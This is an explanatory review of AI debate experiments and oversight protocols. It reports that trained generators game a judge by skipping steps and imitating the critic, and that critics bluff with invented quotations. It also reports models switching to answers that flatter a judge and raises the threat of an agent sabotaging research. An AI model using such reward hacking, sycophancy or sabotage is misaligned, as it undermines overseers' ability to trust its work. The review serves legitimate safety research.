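The opponent in a debate made people harder to mislead than they were in a consultancy, but no easier to correct. Of all those who began with the false statement, 19 of 54 changed to the true one after a debate and 16 of 39 did after a consultancy. Of those who began with the true statement, only 4 of 38 abandoned it after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy. Consultants defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, and people followed them in both directions. People's average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 during consultancies.

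These biases were mild. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and confidence before the debate averaged only 58. Accuracy rose about four points more for people who started out less confident than for the others, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Even so, the mistaken judges' final accuracy was no higher than 48% in any version of the experiment.

As in the model, debaters who could choose sides would still do slightly better arguing the false answer to mistaken judges, if they could recognise them. If they couldn't, they would do better arguing for the truth, which judges overall chose 58% of the time.

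Another 89 people read a debate about one subtopic and then answered a question about a different one. Those with a mistaken general belief got 31% right on the question before the debate and 48% right on the new question afterwards. The higher score could mean that the debate changed their general belief and not just their answer to one question. But the two questions may have differed in difficulty, and the overall result after the debate was not significantly better than guessing.

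The closest study of judges with stronger beliefs is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). It used claims about COVID-19 because many people hold firm and opposing views on the subject. Experts had checked each of the 121 claims against scientific papers. The study compared debate with consultancy for people who started from different beliefs, and also tried AI judges on claims about climate change.

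Carro and colleagues report that their participants gained more from debate than those of Rahman and colleagues. This would be expected if firmer beliefs are harder to shift, but Rahman and colleagues' participants also started out more accurate and so had less room to improve.

### Trusting the system under review

A judge may also favour an answer because a capable AI system gave it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave a probability for each option, read an answer from GPT-4, and gave their probabilities again. They spent about 20 more minutes researching the question online before making their final judgment. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received questions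 that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with the suggested questions and 74% without them, so they would have been about as accurate if they had copied GPT-4's answers without doing any research.

GPT-4 was right three times in four, so participants' initial trust in it was sensible and not in itself an answer bias. But when GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after trying to check it. Someone with sound starting probabilities who weighed the findings correctly would, on average, lose confidence in the wrong answers. Participants did move further toward GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

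Their written explanations suggest this happened because many took the absence of contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Experts thought that only 39% of the questions GPT-4 suggested for its 12 wrong answers would have pointed a non-expert toward the truth.

A debate opponent would have had a reason to supply the missing objection. Recchia and colleagues came close to testing a full debate in a preliminary experiment where 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them also read one AI-written argument for each option. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the model alone, so the paired arguments may have helped a little. The arguments did not respond to each other, so neither side had to defend a claim against an objection.

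This kind of trust could affect a real debate if the judge knows, or can guess, which answer the system would normally give. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned with human goals. The judge may already be inclined to believe it, because the model is usually right about other things and the judge's institution would welcome the news.

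### AI judges with a belief set by prompt

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI judges. Most of these models already knew the facts. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, chose the true statement 85% of the time before reading a debate. To create mistaken judges, the researchers put a false general belief in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and told the model to respond from that perspective. These are the results for five judges given false beliefs:

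| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

The changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash are small enough to be due to chance. The other three changes probably aren't, although the researchers did not adjust these particular tests for the number of tests they ran. GPT-5.2 is the most striking case. Without an assigned belief, debate raised its accuracy from 85% to 90%, so it could follow the arguments.

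When Claude was the judge, consultancy had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose from 11% to 21% for judges with the false belief and fell from 92% to 75% for those with the correct belief. A lone consultant seems to have pulled Claude toward whichever answer they defended. When there were two debaters, Claude usually sided with the one who agreed with its instructions.

This may reflect obedience more than stubbornness. Before the debate, a judge that has been told supersonic aircraft don't exist must work out which statement about 1970s policy fits that belief. The debate makes the connection obvious, because the rules required each debater to argue from one of the two general beliefs. A model that faithfully followed the belief it was given would therefore do worse after the debate if that belief was false and better if it was correct. GPT-5.2 did both, falling to 5.6% with false beliefs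 and rising from 86% to 99% with correct ones.

The prompts are consistent with this reading. Carro and colleagues told judges to respond "authentically" from the assigned belief and ignore their general knowledge, but also allowed them to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that models may have interpreted these instructions as conflicting. A mistaken person in their study could gain the knowledge they lacked from the debate, whereas a prompted model already had that knowledge but was told not to use it.

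The measurements also suggest that people and prompted models differ. People's general beliefs matched their choice of specific statement 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the prompted models. Among people pooled from two of the experiments, 61% were right after the debate, but 75% of those who put their confidence at 85 or higher were right. In the experiments with panels of AI judges, by contrast, confidence depended mostly on the assigned belief, as agreeing with it added 10 points and being right added only 3.5.

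The researchers also tried a different way of installing beliefs in three small open models, altering the models' internal activity to resemble that of a character such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. In two of the models, this alone barely produced the false beliefs. The small models also had a role bias large enough to obscure any other effect. With no belief installed, Gemma-3-4B chose the true statement 68% of the time when the argument for it came first and 27% when it came second.

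Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges beliefs through prompts and got a more encouraging result. According to Carro and colleagues, Rahman's judges with personas outperformed both people and AI judges without personas. The effect of a prompted belief evidently depends a good deal on the prompt and the model. These experiments are useful for anyone planning to use AI judges, especially judges whose instructions contain a mistaken assumption, but they are weak evidence about how a mistaken person would respond.

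### Juries and panels

Several judges might correct a bias that one judge can't, if they don't all share it. Carro and colleagues tested this with 216 people who had judged debates separately, sorting them afterwards into groups of three who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study.

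The gain was again uneven. Voting seems to have helped where most judges already had the correct general belief and made little difference where most were mistaken. Groups with a correct majority ended at 83%, or 86% with weighted votes, compared with 70% for single judges with the correct belief in the main experiment. Groups with a mistaken majority ended at 42%, or 44% weighted, compared with 44% for single judges with a mistaken belief.

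In another experiment, discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. People read a debate, gave their answers and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% after, although their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among those with mistaken general beliefs, accuracy was 48% both times. People who deliberated with two AI judges, each given a different belief, improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could be due to chance.

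AI judges were more inclined to follow the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. The minority judges who gave in were, if anything, more often the ones with the correct belief. When panels had to reach a unanimous answer, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mainly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the right answer during discussion.

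Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when seven judges came from a random mix of five models, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% with seven copies of Claude. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different demographic personas, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably change final accuracy. Voting also did not correct panels of Claude copies in which most judges had the false belief. With three judges, these panels chose the true statement 12% of the time both before and after the debate.

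### How firm the biases were

A judge who keeps a mistaken answer after a debate may be impossible to persuade, or may have needed a better debate. In the main experiment by Carro and colleagues, 23 of the 36 people who began with a mistaken answer kept it, but each had read no more than 600 words of argument. Some of them would presumably have changed their minds after another round or a clearer example. So for mild beliefs about unfamiliar technology, perhaps at most two-thirds of mistaken judges can't be persuaded, and the true share could be much lower. The syllogism experiments also suggest that people can be persuaded against their beliefs, since they accepted nearly half of the valid arguments for conclusions they found unbelievable, without anyone urging them to.

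These experiments suggest that an answer bias is more often strong than immovable, at least when the question is factual and the judge has little at stake. None of them involved a judge who badly wanted one answer to be true, like the traveller set on Bali or the researcher hoping a safety scheme works, though the COVID-19 claims come closest.

But a judge's belief can shift a lot and still fall short of the even odds at which switching to the truth becomes worthwhile. The debates took people with mistaken beliefs from 20% to 44%, a shift of about 1.2 in log-odds. The same shift would bring a group that started at 24% just to 50%, and a group that started at 5% only to 14%. The shift may also differ between groups, since it was about a third as large in people with correct beliefs.

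The debaters in that experiment also didn't know what the judges believed. The honest debater couldn't tell which judges most needed to hear about Concorde, and the dishonest one couldn't tell which were ready to believe that no such aircraft had flown. Telling both debaters what the judge believes would help each of them tailor its argument.

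## Experiments on debaters: which side they choose and what training teaches them

A debater that knows what the judge believes can tailor its argument and, if it is free to choose a side, defend the answer the judge favours. The log-odds model predicts that both debaters will choose that answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this prediction by describing a judge to language models and letting them pick a side.

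### Choosing a side to suit the judge

The researchers first had to find out what each model believed. They collected 300 opinion questions, mostly moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

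For each remaining question, the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. For example, when a model put duty ahead of retribution, they described the judge as a vindictive person inclined toward vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and win, and asked it to choose which of two opposing answers to defend.

When the prompt described the judge, all four models often dropped the answer they had given as their own, but they rarely did so when asked the same question without that description. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Carro and colleagues conclude that the models tended to prefer the answer that suited the judge over the one they believed.

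Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often before a debate than before a consultancy, as you might expect, since an opponent can attack an answer that the model itself thinks is wrong. But o3 and GPT-4o switched more often before a debate.

A debater that knows what the judge wants to hear will often say it, at least when the prompt draws attention to the judge's character. In the experiment, after one model chose an answer, the researchers gave the other model the opposite answer, then repeated the debate with the other model choosing. Both models could choose the same answer, but they never argued for it in the same debate, so the experiment doesn't show two debaters settling on one answer and leaving nobody to object.

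The models also hadn't been trained on debate wins and losses. They were following an instruction to persuade, and a habit from earlier training of agreeing with people may have contributed. Since the questions had no agreed answers, nobody can say how often a switch took a model from a right answer to a wrong one.

Debaters had chosen their own sides in at least one earlier experiment. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues let one debater choose its answer and made the other oppose it, to test whether a model that believes an answer can persuade a weaker judge of it even when the answer is wrong. As Carro and colleagues point out, the model saw only the question when it chose, and didn't know it was choosing the side it would try to win with. It therefore had little reason to consider which answer the judge leaned toward.

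### What the real judge preferred

The vindictive judge existed only in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, and although Carro and colleagues told it to be objective, it had strong preferences of its own.

In one set of debates, both debaters wrote each round without seeing what the other was writing. Haiku judged each question 24 times, with different debaters and with the sides swapped. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question went to the same answer. A judge tossing a coin would average about 58%, because the more popular answer is identified only after the verdicts are counted. The verdicts evidently depended much more on which answer a debater defended than on which model defended it. Carro and colleagues suspect that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial role, although one answer may have had better arguments available.

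A debater that knew this judge and could choose sides would have a clear reason to defend the more popular answer, because defending the less popular one would win only about 15% of the time.

The models were also more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, debaters would have a reason not to adopt the judge's favourite answer when they don't believe it, because they would argue for it less persuasively.

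A less encouraging explanation is that the advantage came from the judge's prior. The four debaters seem to have shared many moral priorities, and Haiku, the judge, may have shared them too, in which case it usually already preferred the answer a debater believed.

Another result from Carro and colleagues fits this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared the arguments each debater model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, so the debaters apparently wrote better arguments for the side that lost more often. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, which a rater with a style bias may score too highly. But if the ratings are sound, Haiku's verdicts depended more on which answer was defended than on how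 well it was argued.

The researchers also ran debates in which the second debater read the first one's argument before replying, and had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, and in five of the six pairings the second debater won far more than half. Carro and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the judge, but the rules alone could produce this advantage, as they do in Kovařík and Carey's model.

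The second speaker's advantage could also come from how the models got their sides. The first speaker always chose its answer, often to please a judge who wasn't judging the debate. The second speaker got the other answer, which was often the one the models believed and the real judge preferred. The researchers alternated which model went first, but this doesn't solve the problem, because whichever model went first also chose. Assigning the answers at random would show how much of the advantage comes from speaking second.

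### Paying a critic to find fault

Unlike prompting a model to win, training rewards it for whatever actually wins. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first evidence that training language models to debate made judges more accurate. A 2023 project had found no significant improvement. Arnesen and colleagues assigned sides, so each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They expected better debaters to produce better verdicts as long as models' ability to refute arguments grew along with their ability to make them.

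*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), tested whether an opponent stops a model from learning to exploit the judge. The game works like this:

1. A generator reads a maths problem, reasons privately and writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. A critic reads the problem and the solution, and writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
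3. A weaker model judges whether the final answer is correct. It gives eight independent verdicts.
4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is one minus that share. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. Training updates the one model that plays both roles, while the judge stays the same throughout.

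The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

In this game, the generator may give any answer, but the critic's side is assigned, because it gains only when the judge rejects that answer. The two players therefore can't settle on one answer and share the rewards, as they can when both choose freely. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end. A prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour.

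Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to write solutions that sounded authoritative, skipped steps and imitated the participants meant to check them. One solution to a puzzle about a secretary typing nine letters gave the answer 128 instead of 704, because it assumed that letter 9 always reaches the pile before the typing resumes. The generator wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", using the critic's name although this run had no critic, and called the answer an "easy win". The judge accepted it. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained this kind of imitation. By then the judge's explanations had begun to shrink, and they eventually fell from about 3,000 words to 500.

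The judge accepted plausible solutions too readily. This role bias favours the generator, so a critic gains by working against it. The critics learned to point out skipped steps and unsupported claims. In one minimisation problem, the generator assumed that a quantity could reach the edge of its range. The critic explained in under 100 words that the equation had only one real root at that point, while the problem needed three. The judge worked through the objection and rejected the solution.

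With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance. The generator's late solutions no longer showed the tricks it had learned alone, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. These were its best results on problems held back from training:

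| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on a fallible judge and training on the correct answers. Peak accuracy improved by only two points, and the researchers warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of this improvement by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, since nobody can tell when to stop training without knowing the correct answers.

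Some of this stability may have come from slower learning. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value and trained the generator on only half of each batch. But slower learning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn produced no better results than having no critic, which suggests the critic had to adapt as the generator did.

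By contrast, in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that optimising both sides worked about as well as optimising only the proposer against a fixed critic on programming, logic and formal mathematics tasks. Their method doesn't train the model. It generates many responses and keeps the ones that do best with the judge. Selecting among responses a model can already write may put less pressure on the judge than training does, so a fixed critic may be enough there but fall behind during training.

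Competition without argument didn't help either. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The generator learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The solutions competed, but the setup included no way to point out the flaws in either one. This is roughly what you would expect if a debater's ability to object matters more than having a rival.

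### Training can also teach honesty

Kenton and colleagues also told some generators to give wrong answers and deceive the judge. Early in training, the generators followed this instruction but sometimes revealed it to the judge, as when one wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." As training went on, they ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, eventually reaching about the same peak accuracy as the others.

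The log-odds model predicts this when the judge usually recognises a correct answer. It happened with or without a critic, so the critic can't be the only cause. Without a critic, however, the generator later learned to exploit the judge. The generator can learn either honesty or trickery from the same rewards, depending on which works better at that stage of training.

Tricks have an advantage over mathematics because a trick that works on the judge may work on nearly every problem, while a piece of mathematics helps with only a few. The researchers found some evidence for this when they trained on a fifth of the problems. A generator rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap in reward was smaller for a generator rewarded by the judge, apparently because learning to convince the judge carried over more easily. A trick used on many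 problems would also give a critic with an incentive to expose it many chances to do so.

But a critic may know whether an answer is right and still be unable to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers held the generator fixed and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too stubborn to change its first impression. With a stubborn judge, an opponent would have a reason to correct an error but be unable to do so.

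### When the critic exploits the judge

Kenton and colleagues set the 150-word limit because, in preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. The judge was biased toward verbose arguments. The researchers think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

This style bias might seem to cancel out, because the generator could also write at length. Even in the main experiment, the word limit didn't apply to its solution.

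Length probably helps the critic more than the generator. Each step added to a solution is another place where something could be wrong. A longer critique raises more objections, and the judge needs to believe only one of them to reject the solution. The critic also writes after seeing the solution, so it can target specific steps, while the generator has to guess which ones the critic will attack.

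The log-odds formula shows how this could spoil the training. Let L now be the log-odds that the judge accepts a solution, and suppose the evidence adds 1.2 to L for a correct solution and subtracts 1.2 for an incorrect one. If length has no effect, the judge accepts 77% of correct solutions and 23% of incorrect ones. Now suppose both debaters write at length, which adds 0.5 to L when the generator does it and subtracts 3.0 when the critic does. The judge then accepts 21% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, so the gap shrinks from 54 percentage points to 19. The generator would lose most of the time whether it was right or wrong, so it would have less reason to get the answer right.

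Because the reward was zero-sum, the generator had plenty to gain from pointing out the critic's padding. But it spoke only once in the two-turn game, before the critic had written anything. It could warn the judge about long-winded critics, though it couldn't say which objections were empty.

A longer version of the game adds a rebuttal by the generator. The researchers tried it, with word limits, on a judge they had weakened by turning off its private reasoning and restricting its answers to fewer than 50 words. In the two-turn game, the critic constantly bluffed this judge, which was easily swayed. The critic invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold or capital letters.

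When the generator could reply, it too used bold type and capitals and accused the critic in turn, but the judge went back to considering the mathematics. The judge's verdicts remained more reliable than in the two-turn game, and the generator became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. One explanation is that the two players' emphasis partly cancelled out once both could use it. But the rebuttal also let the generator correct false claims about its solution, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

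In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal gave no advantage. Gould and colleagues found that more rounds helped in the settings where their optimisation had begun to exploit the judge. Both results suggest that a reply is most useful when the judge is already being misled.

### Two studies with different critics

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, used a similar game, again with a fixed judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator in that study became more accurate, while the critic learned to win with spurious critiques and judge hacking got worse. In their own study, Kenton and colleagues found that adding a critic reduced judge hacking. Both studies trained models on maths problems, used a weaker language model as judge, and compared debate with a generator working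 alone and with training on correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues think the difficulty of the problems explains some of the difference. Wells and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, which could already solve most of the problems in their study and judge most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. In Kenton and colleagues' study, both the generator and the critic still had a lot of room to improve. They also used more capable models and updated all of the models' parameters.

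The difficulty of the problems could affect the critic's incentives. Suppose a critic wins only when the judge rejects a solution. If 5% of solutions are wrong, the critic can win by pointing out a real error in one case out of twenty, and in the rest it can win only by misleading the judge. If 30% are wrong, it has many more chances to win by being useful. So a critic's incentives might get worse as the generator improves, even if the judge's biases stay the same.

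In the study by Kenton and colleagues, however, roughly a quarter of solutions on new problems were still wrong at the peak, and the critic still invented errors. Invented errors do little damage if the judge checks them. In one example, the generator correctly found that a problem about geometric sequences had two solutions, 64 and 1/4. The critic claimed that the generator's treatment of a special case contradicted itself, but the judge rechecked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

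### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

If a judge accepts wrong solutions too easily, a critic that always objects gains by exposing them. If the judge rejects too many right solutions, the critic gains by leaving that mistake uncorrected, so only the generator has a reason to correct it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured these errors separately on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, using five pairs of models in which the debater was stronger than the judge. A proposer gave a solution and a critic said whether it agreed, so both could be right. Neither the proposer nor the critic was trained to win. In the consultancies used for comparison, the proposer defended its own solution.

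In three of the five pairs, debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts. Judges in these pairs accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected right solutions about as often. Consultancy had made judges more willing to agree with the proposer whether it was right or wrong. In debate, the critic gave them specific reasons to disagree, such as an input on which a program would fail.

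Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards flawed reasoning rather than just withholding a reward. This holds when rejections are occasional, but Kenton and colleagues' critic won on almost every problem, so even correct answers would rarely earn a reward.

Before seeing any argument, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B accepted too many solutions, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct ones. The largest change in Opus 4.5's verdicts, by count, was that it accepted more correct solutions. The critic could help with this because it was free to agree. A critic whose reward was one minus the generator's would have no reason to tell an overly strict judge that a solution was right.

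When the untrained critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions rather than inventing flaws. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained, by contrast, rarely conceded by the end. So the results for untrained critics may not hold if training rewards critics for every rejection. Such training could lead critics to expose more wrong answers, but also to persuade judges to reject more right ones.

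In the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference. The critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they had little to contribute. The judges also became less careful when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution for itself 67% to 82% of the time in the two versions of consultancy, but only 16% to 31% in the two versions of debate. It tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it. Judges in the three successful pairs usually kept checking.

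With only five pairs, it's hard to say what makes the difference. The paper attributes it to the critic's advantage over the judge and the judge's willingness to check. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later post by the same researchers, adds a set of maths problems and attributes the difference to whether the judge has a minimum level of ability. These explanations overlap, since a more able judge is probably better at checking a critique.

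In the three successful pairs, Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds of argument after the critic's opening hardly changed the verdicts, which were the same with and without those rounds 94% to 99% of the time. But their critics had no incentive to mislead the judge, so the proposers had fewer false accusations to answer. A proposer may need its rebuttal much more against a critic trained to win.

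## Protocol changes for each kind of bias

A rebuttal is one of several rule changes that can stop a debater from benefiting from a judge's taste in style or from its place in the speaking order. These changes are fairly easy to make, because designers can give two debaters equal space, or have them trade places, without knowing which of them is right. They can't remove an answer bias this way. If the Alaska agent and the Bali agent trade places, the traveller still wants to go to Bali. Designers instead have to change the judge or rely less on the judge's opinion, and both tend to be harder.

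### Equal space

Equal word limits are the simplest remedy for a judge's bias toward longer arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* limited each debater to 100 words a turn, mainly to hold people's attention. The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues needed a limit to stop it from winning on length alone.

Tight word limits leave less room for nuance, and they don't affect both sides equally. Suppose it takes 20 words to allege a problem with a travel plan and 60 to explain why the problem isn't serious. In a 100-word turn, one debater can make five allegations and the other can fully answer only one. The rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) treat any argument that a debater fails to address as conceded. Under that rule and a 100-word limit, the second debater would concede four allegations by default.

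Ending a debate early is risky too. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judges of debates between people could stop whenever they liked. They stopped too soon, after one round, in 25% of the debates they got wrong, and were swayed by rhetoric or style in only 8%. Trained AI debaters may be better at rhetoric than those people were, but shortening debates to keep rhetoric out could easily cause more errors than it prevents.

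Designers could instead leave the speeches alone and correct the verdicts afterwards. None of the debate experiments described so far did this, but Liu and colleagues' analysis shows how it might work. They gave each trick sometimes to one side and sometimes to the other, so they could estimate its average advantage, about 0.35 in log-odds, without using the right answers. If 60 of 100 judges sided with a debater who used such a trick, the log-odds would be 0.41. Subtracting 0.35 leaves 0.06, or about 51%, which is close to a tie.

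That correction depends on the accuracy of the estimated shift, which Liu and colleagues put between 2.9 and 14.2 percentage points, or roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in log-odds. With the low estimate, the debater with 60 votes still wins with 57% after correction, but with the high estimate it loses with 46%. Longer arguments also tend to contain more content, so adjusting for length would penalise a debater for adding a good reason. Debaters trained against adjusted verdicts would also have an incentive to switch to tricks that nobody is measuring.

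The same arithmetic can't remove an answer bias. Designers can add padding to either answer, but they can't swap which answer is true to see whether the judge's preference changes. A judge that nearly always picks the same answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, may be biased or may have received better evidence for that answer.

### Trading places

The usual remedy for a role bias is to show the judge the debate in both orders. In the study by Carro and colleagues, both debaters wrote each round at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. The researchers could then present the two arguments in either order, which turned 100 debates into 200. When debaters take turns, the second speech responds to the first, so designers have to rerun the whole debate with the roles reversed. Simultaneous writing avoids the rerun, but neither debater can answer the other's final argument.

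Swapping the order of the arguments makes the contest fairer to the debaters but doesn't make the judge more accurate. Gemma-3-4B, a small model that strongly favoured whichever argument came first, was right just under 48% of the time across both orders, down from 72% before it read any arguments. And when a judge's two verdicts disagree, designers have to split the reward or discard the debate, so they learn very little from running the judge twice.

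A rebuttal lets the first speaker answer the critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adding a rebuttal partly made up for a weakened judge but gave no advantage with the normal one. It also gives the judge another speech to read and moves the last word from the critic to the first speaker. Liu and colleagues made the last word less valuable by banning new evidence from the closing speeches, but under that ban, a debater who notices important evidence late can't mention it.

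Judges may also favour a debater because they know who it is. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) uses a jury of different AI models that votes on transcripts with the speakers' identities removed. Removing identities should help against a preference for a particular model, but it helps less against a preference for critics, because a judge can usually recognise a critique.

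### What the safety case assumes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows why the errors that remain after these measures matter. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one in this paper is for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The argument is that debate training leaves the agent wrong in only a small fraction of cases, and that the setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

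The UK AI Security Institute's researchers compare debate with an ideal procedure in which judges rule on every possible line of argument and counterargument. This would take far too many rulings to carry out. A debate follows only one line, but good debaters should choose it so that the result is the same. Irving, one of the researchers, has pointed out that a systematic bias in the judges can make even the ideal procedure unsafe, in which case perfectly trained debaters would only reproduce its mistakes.

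Under the safety case, random errors should average out over training. For systematic errors, the argument depends on assuming both that people's judgments stay close enough to the truth and that the AI model standing in for those people during training stays close enough to their judgments. The researchers would test the first assumption with trial debates, comparing verdicts with known answers in fields such as maths.

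They also list what could go wrong with that evidence. Nobody knows how low systematic error needs to be, judges who do well on maths may do badly on questions where nobody can check them, and a search for known biases won't find unknown ones. The researchers expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They make it easier by excluding questions that involve value judgments and keeping to AI research, where they expect people to be less biased. But Irving expects people to be too optimistic about whether a new safety scheme works, which is also a question about AI research.

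Repeating the debate doesn't help much when judges want to believe a paper's conclusion. The safety case requires each of the agent's research papers to pass several debates in a row before anyone uses it. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate by luck, it has a 0.8% chance of passing three. But if the judges want to believe its conclusion so badly that it passes 95% of the time, it still has an 86% chance of passing three.

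The researchers are tentatively optimistic that better tools, a better choice of judges and better rules can help. They suggest one rule that would let debaters block claims about which people are likely to be systematically wrong.

### Letting the doubter overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, posted in May 2025, Irving worked out a version of that rule. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most some small fraction of questions, written ε (epsilon), but that nobody knows which ones. The debate then goes like this:

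1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
2. Bob marks the questions on which he refuses to accept the judge's answer.
3. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of all questions. In symbols, if R(x) = 1 means that Bob has marked question x, the chance that R(x) = 1 for a question drawn from an agreed distribution μ can't exceed ε.
4. Alice and Bob argue. Whenever the argument comes down to an unmarked question, the judge answers it. If the question is marked, Bob gives whatever answer he likes.
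5. Alice wins only if her statement still holds up.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may mark 100. Alice says the traveller can go to Bali, and her whole case rests on the judge's belief that the passport will arrive in time. Bob marks that question and answers no, and Alice loses. If she has 101 separate arguments, each resting on a different question, Bob can't mark every question and she wins with an argument he missed. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors, wherever those errors fall.

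Unlike assigning sides, this means the opponent, Bob, doesn't have to persuade the judge of anything on the questions he marks. He also doesn't have to prove that the judge is biased on those questions, because the rules let him overrule correct answers too.

The protocol is deliberately asymmetric. True statements with weak support fail along with false ones, so if Alice loses, the user can conclude only that her support was too weak.

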